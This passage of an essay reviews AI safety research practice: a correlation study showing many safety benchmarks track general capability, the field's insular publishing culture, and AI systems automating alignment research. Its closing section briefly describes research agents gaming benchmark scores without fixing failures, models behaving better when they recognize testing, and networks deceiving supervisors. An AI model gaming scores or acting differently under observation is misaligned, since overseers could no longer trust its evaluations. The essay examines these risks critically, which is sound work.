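$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j.$$

3. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

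The capabilities score alone accounts for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. A small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a large Mixtral model 4.85. To compare rankings, the team used Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a safety benchmark puts five models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that the top two trade places and so do the bottom two. Four of the differences are then 1, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

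| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long stories | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
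| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first five safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they studied. Some of the researchers had helped create ETHICS, which did badly, as well as MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which did well, so they do not seem to have favored their own work.

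A high correlation means that a company can probably raise its score by training a larger model, without any safety research. The correlation may be partly due to the companies with the most capable models also doing the most safety training. But that can't be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% among models that had not yet had chat training.

The correlation suggests that truthfulness, at least as TruthfulQA measures it, will improve anyway and needs less help from safety researchers. That doesn't make truthfulness unimportant, since people need AI systems to tell the truth. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero.

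Ren and colleagues go beyond their evidence in extending this criticism to scalable oversight. QuALITY does rank models by ability, but debate experiments use it to compare the same judge with and without a debate, so a difference between the two conditions can't come from a more capable judge. Ren and colleagues answer that such precautions rarely last, because later researchers drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. In tests of robustness to corrupted images, for instance, early measures corrected for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

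They prefer measures that ability can't improve. The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But on a simple version of the score for yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second about 0.05. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

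Ren and colleagues distrust the kind of reasoning Wentworth relies on. They think abstract arguments about future AI have been a poor guide to research, and that people should measure which problems remain as models grow. Both sides want work that will still matter for much more capable systems. But measurement only works for comparing problems that have benchmarks, and the team had to leave out transparency and hidden backdoors because neither had an established one.

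Many technical researchers share the worry about scores. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Several of those with technical backgrounds complained that their colleagues reduce complicated harms to one number. Yet technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than other researchers did. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in such studies than most of their colleagues.

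### Forums, prizes and trust

If scores can mislead, a field depends more on people willing to say a result is wrong. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student may read the community's arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them, and enter a contest that the same community funds and judges. The ELK prizes worked much like this, with ARC's own staff setting the problem and choosing the winners.

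This account explains how a mistaken idea could spread among people who trust one another, but a correct idea could spread the same way, so it doesn't show that any particular idea is mistaken. Universities also train, hire and judge their own researchers.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how far the AI safety community has moved from academic peer review. The AI professor David Krueger says most academics considered the community "very fringe" until recently. Safety researchers gave Krueger reasons for avoiding academic venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. Transformer's criticism is a little more credible because the publication gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

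This distance has caused problems. Interpretability researchers repeated work that language researchers had already done. Transformer also cites a paper that compares studies of AI "scheming" with research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the apes did. Many of the researchers who study scheming know one another and expect dangerous AI soon, so they too may see what they expect. Company researchers face a different pressure. A former OpenAI employee described a review process that focused mostly on how a paper would look, and said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its harms.

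However, there are good reasons to publish informally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, notes that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models appear every few weeks. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly, and overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

The best evidence for informal publication is how researchers have used it. Barnes and Christiano posted the flaw they had found in their own debate method, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a tool it had spent years developing. Academic journal editors have seldom been keen on negative results. Readers corrected Stephen McAleese's count of safety researchers in the comments, and Wentworth's critics answered him in public with data. But a forum gets corrections only from its readers, and many of the academics who could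 have spotted the repeated work did not read it.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that safety researchers should adopt stricter rules than the rest of AI. Most AI research has to show what a system can do, Navaie argues, whereas safety research has to show that something will not happen, even rarely and even when someone tries to cause it. A method that works 99.9% of the time may therefore be useless for safety even if it would be excellent elsewhere in AI.

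His proposal has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. It also has four levels of disclosure, which let researchers show dangerous or confidential findings to a reviewer without publishing them. It aims to make claims easy to check, not to certify that a system is safe.

In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. The sample is very small, and he coded it alone. The test is also harsh, because most replications can happen only after a paper comes out. Still, a company could commission one before publication, much as OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Whoever does this first will publish more slowly than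 competitors, so Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem.

### When AI systems do the research

In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had mitigated ten categories of alignment failure, as measured by public benchmarks. This kind of work suits an AI system well because it can try an idea, see the score and try again many times a day. Without a score, a person has to judge each attempt, as METR's staff did with the evaluations that models designed.

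The gap between problems with a score and problems without one will therefore probably widen. One comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* had already raised this worry, predicting that AI models would be much better at practical safety work than at the core problems.

Faster progress on a benchmark may also mean less than it used to. A research agent that makes thousands of attempts may find a change that improves the score without fixing the failure, and the models it works on may behave better only because they recognize that they are being tested. DeepMind's gridworlds partly addressed this problem in 2017 by including a second score that the agent being tested never saw. Anyone who uses AI to improve scores on alignment benchmarks needs something similar.

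In *leogao's Shortform*, Leo Gao makes a more hopeful argument, similar to a proof by induction. If models about as well aligned as today's can do alignment research honestly, then aligning today's models is real progress, because they can help align the next generation. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned but maintains that this does not solve alignment. Even a model that does research honestly can be wrong about something nobody knows how to check, and the error may pass to the next generation.

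Automation could also weaken Wentworth's first premise. People leave hard problems partly because they need results to get the next grant or job, which AI agents don't need. A funder could put a thousand agents on ELK for a year and accept that most would fail, but someone would still have to recognize a solution. ARC's contest on random networks avoids this problem for one small part of its research by giving entrants a number to beat, so AI agents can work on it immediately. Nobody yet has a comparable number for networks that have learned to deceive their supervisors.
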